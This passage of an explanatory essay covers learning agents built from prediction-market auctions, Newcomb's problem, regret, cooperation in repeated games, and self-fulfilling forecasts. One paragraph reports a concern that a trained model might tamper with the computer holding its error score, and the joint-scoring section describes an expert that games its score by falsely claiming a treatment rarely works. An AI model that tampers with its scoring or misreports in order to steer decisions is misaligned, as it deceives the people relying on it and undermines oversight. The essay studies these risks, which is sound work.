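Both theorems are about long-run averages and don't bound how long the agent takes to learn, so the complaint about missing rates applies to them too. They also assume that the next decision always arrives and that no reward is below 0. With the auction, the agent tests bad options less and less often, which is an improvement on exploring a fixed 1% of the time. But it still keeps testing any hypothesis whose promises stay high enough, and one test of a fatal option is enough to destroy it.

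The agent considers only the current reward. If repairing a machine pays nothing today but adds 10 dollars to tomorrow's reward, a hypothesis that recommends the repair can't accurately promise more than zero today. A higher bid could pay off if the hypothesis also won tomorrow's auction, but another hypothesis might outbid it then and collect the 10 dollars. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions could deal with this problem.

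### Newcomb's problem and regret

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take only the closed box, because that choice pays well whenever the agent makes it.

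The guarantee requires the predictor to be right even in test rounds. In Garrabrant's version, with a bonus for being expected to take the 5, an agent that usually takes the 10 gets only about 6 dollars when it tests the 5. A hypothesis that predicts 104 dollars would therefore fail its tests, giving the agent grounds to reject it. The new theory solves Newcomb's problem when the predictor can foresee the tests, but it doesn't guarantee success otherwise.

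Learning theorists usually judge such agents by their regret. In the problem with options A and B, regret can't vanish if the agent can't randomise. If it chooses A, it gets 0.5 when B would have given it 1, and if it chooses B, it would have done better with A.

Randomising solves this problem but creates a stranger one. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first pays 0.25 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more:

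| p | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that always takes the second option has no regret and earns the least. Its regret is low only because its behaviour makes both options worth little. I think this is a good reason not to judge an agent by its regret when rewards depend on what others predict about it, although people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may disagree.

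### Two agents in one game

When two of these agents play a game against each other repeatedly, each earns at least as much in the long run as it could guarantee by sticking to a single move. For any outcome, or mixture of outcomes, that gives each player more than this guaranteed amount, there are two agents that meet the conditions and whose moves settle into frequencies as close to it as you like.

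Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 dollars, mutual defection pays each 1 dollar, and a lone defector gets 4 dollars while the other player gets nothing. Mutual cooperation pays more than the 1 dollar a player can guarantee by defecting, so the agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time. Two well-known learning methods, fictitious play and regret minimisation, always end in defection in this game.

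In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate their reward at 2 dollars. In occasional test rounds, one agent tries a move while the other makes the move that hurts the first agent most. The hypothesis "defect and expect 4 dollars" is therefore tested only against a defector. Each test earns 1 dollar, so the hypothesis's total shortfall grows by 3 dollars each time.

The agents cooperate because they never see in their tests what happens when they defect against a cooperator. They don't fear retaliation in later rounds, since they consider only the current reward. The second condition permits such tests, so "fair testing" is a weak requirement when the opponent can respond to the tests. The proof also sets up the two agents together, with a shared schedule for the test rounds, so it doesn't show that two agents running separate auctions would learn to cooperate. Oesterheld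 and colleagues leave open whether the agents' moves settle into the equilibria that game theorists usually study.

In some games, programs can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two copies of this program do cooperate. Because a proof may take too long to find, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, proposes using a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" in the meantime. The price would forecast the opponent's move, but the program would still need to know how the opponent would respond to a move the program never makes, so the 5 and 10 problem would return.

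Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with added randomness. Their conditions don't require coherent beliefs, and they ask whether a modified version could require them.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

So far, the prices have influenced only the agent that consults them, but they can also influence the events they are about. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads firms to build fewer factories and so makes a recession more likely. Other forecasts prevent what they predict, and Levmore notes that it is often hard to know which effect will be stronger.

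Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the market price of "the bank fails" is low. If the price goes much above 50 cents, depositors panic and the chance rises to 90%. Prices of 5 and 90 cents are both accurate, and traders who know how depositors behave have no reason to trade at either. LIA's market maker would accept whichever price its search reached first, so the order in which it tries fractions could decide whether the bank survives. The logical induction criterion gives no basis for choosing between two accurate forecasts. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that prediction markets can coordinate voters, donors and journalists in this way, and questions whether accuracy is the right standard for a market that does so.

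A trader could also try to profit from the panic by buying 10 shares at 5 cents today and then enough tomorrow to start the panic. The shares it buys tomorrow cost 90 cents, which is then a fair price, while the first 10 have gained 85 cents each. The trader needs two days because everyone in LIA trades at the day's final price, so it can't buy at 5 cents and push the price to 90 on the same day.

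In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that ordinary learning gives forecasters little reward for such manipulation when it requires them to make a less accurate forecast. Suppose one hypothesis makes a slightly worse forecast today because this will make tomorrow's events easy to predict. Any other hypothesis can predict tomorrow's events just as well without making the worse forecast today. Demski calls hypotheses that do this parasites.

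In a Bayesian mixture, the manipulator loses weight to the parasites with every sacrifice, just as the predictor that was right about the even bits lost weight because of the odd ones. Eventually the manipulator has too little influence on the overall forecast to manipulate anything. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward the sacrifice because it keeps track of which actions led to later rewards.

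Something similar should happen in a market. Once other traders notice that the manipulation makes tomorrow's outcome predictable, they buy the same shares and drive up the price, so the manipulator may no longer recover its costs. But in the bank example, starting the panic costs nothing on average, because 90 cents is a fair price once the panic begins. Other traders can remove the profit only if they foresee the panic and buy first.

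Demski describes his intuitions as very rough and asks whether anyone can make the argument formal. He also accepts that the argument applies to the long run. Manipulative hypotheses may be simpler than honest ones, and if so, they could have a lot of influence before the parasites overtake them. Wei Dai objected in the comments that a trained model might pursue a low error score as a goal of its own. A capable enough model could tamper with the computer that stores the score or the correct answer. Parasites wouldn't prevent this, because the manipulation benefits the same forecast that carries it out. Another commenter thought such a goal unlikely, since a model would need a complicated picture of its own computer to have it.

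Forecasters can also influence outcomes through the choices of whoever consults them. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers a decision-maker who asks an expert what would happen under each option and then picks one. An expert who cares only about accuracy will steer the decision-maker toward the more predictable option. Say a new treatment works half the time and an old one always has the same modest effect. If the expert is penalized by squared error, the average penalty is 0.25 for an honest forecast of the new treatment and zero for an honest forecast of the old one. The expert can avoid the penalty by claiming the new treatment almost never works, because the decision-maker then chooses the old one and nobody checks the claim.

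Hudson's solution is to have several experts compete in a zero-sum game. If two equally informed experts are each scored on how much better they do than the other, the new treatment lowers both of their results by 0.25 and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so neither gains by steering the decision-maker away from it. Competition wasn't enough in the 5 and 10 problem, where the better-informed traders had too little money to change the estimate that the agent acted on.
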